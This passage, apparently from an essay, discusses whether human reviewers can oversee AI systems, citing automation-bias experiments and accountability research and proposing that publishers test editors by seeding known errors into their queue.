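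1. Some systems make mistakes that would be unacceptable if nobody supervised them.
2. Policies allow their use on the condition that a person can review or overrule the output.
3. Research suggests that people can't reliably do this. They accept wrong advice, and sometimes overrule good advice.
4. The mistakes therefore continue, but the presence of a reviewer makes the system appear safe and lets officials and vendors blame that person when something goes wrong.

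Green writes about government, where a wrong decision can take away someone's benefits or freedom. His third step also fits the experiments on expert reviewers, in which even doctors trained to evaluate AI did worse when its advice contained errors. His fourth step is less certain for encyclopedias and search answers, since nobody has shown that readers trust an article more because an unnamed editor may have reviewed it.

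Defenders of oversight can reply that a named, responsible person has a reason to check. An editor who could face a lawsuit or lose her job will presumably read more carefully than one whose name appears nowhere. Unlike an anonymous rater, she can also refuse to publish 50 articles a day if she has time to check only two or three.

Some experiments support this reply. In *Accountability and automation bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000), students did a simulated flight task with an automated aid that sometimes failed. Those who expected to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer of the errors that come from relying on the aid. But the earlier *Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998) found that telling professional pilots they were accountable made no significant difference. Pilots who felt responsible of their own accord double-checked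 more often and made fewer errors, though they may have been more careful to begin with.

The evidence from ordinary work is weaker. Lawyers are personally responsible for what they file, yet many still submitted invented cases. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, a bonus for accuracy made no difference, although a small bonus is a much milder incentive than the threat of losing a licence.

Holding people responsible for errors probably works best when they could have checked and didn't. A lawyer can look up a case in minutes, but an editor can't settle the rowing club's date by looking it up, because every cited page gives 1887. If she is liable for errors she can't find, she may drop the claim or give its source in the text, but being liable doesn't help her find the minute book.

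Green would put the burden of proof on the institution. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify its use and show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and the public could then review the plan. A publisher that claims the exemption in Article 50(4) could provide similar evidence by slipping known errors into its editors' queue, removing them before publication and reporting how many the editors caught.
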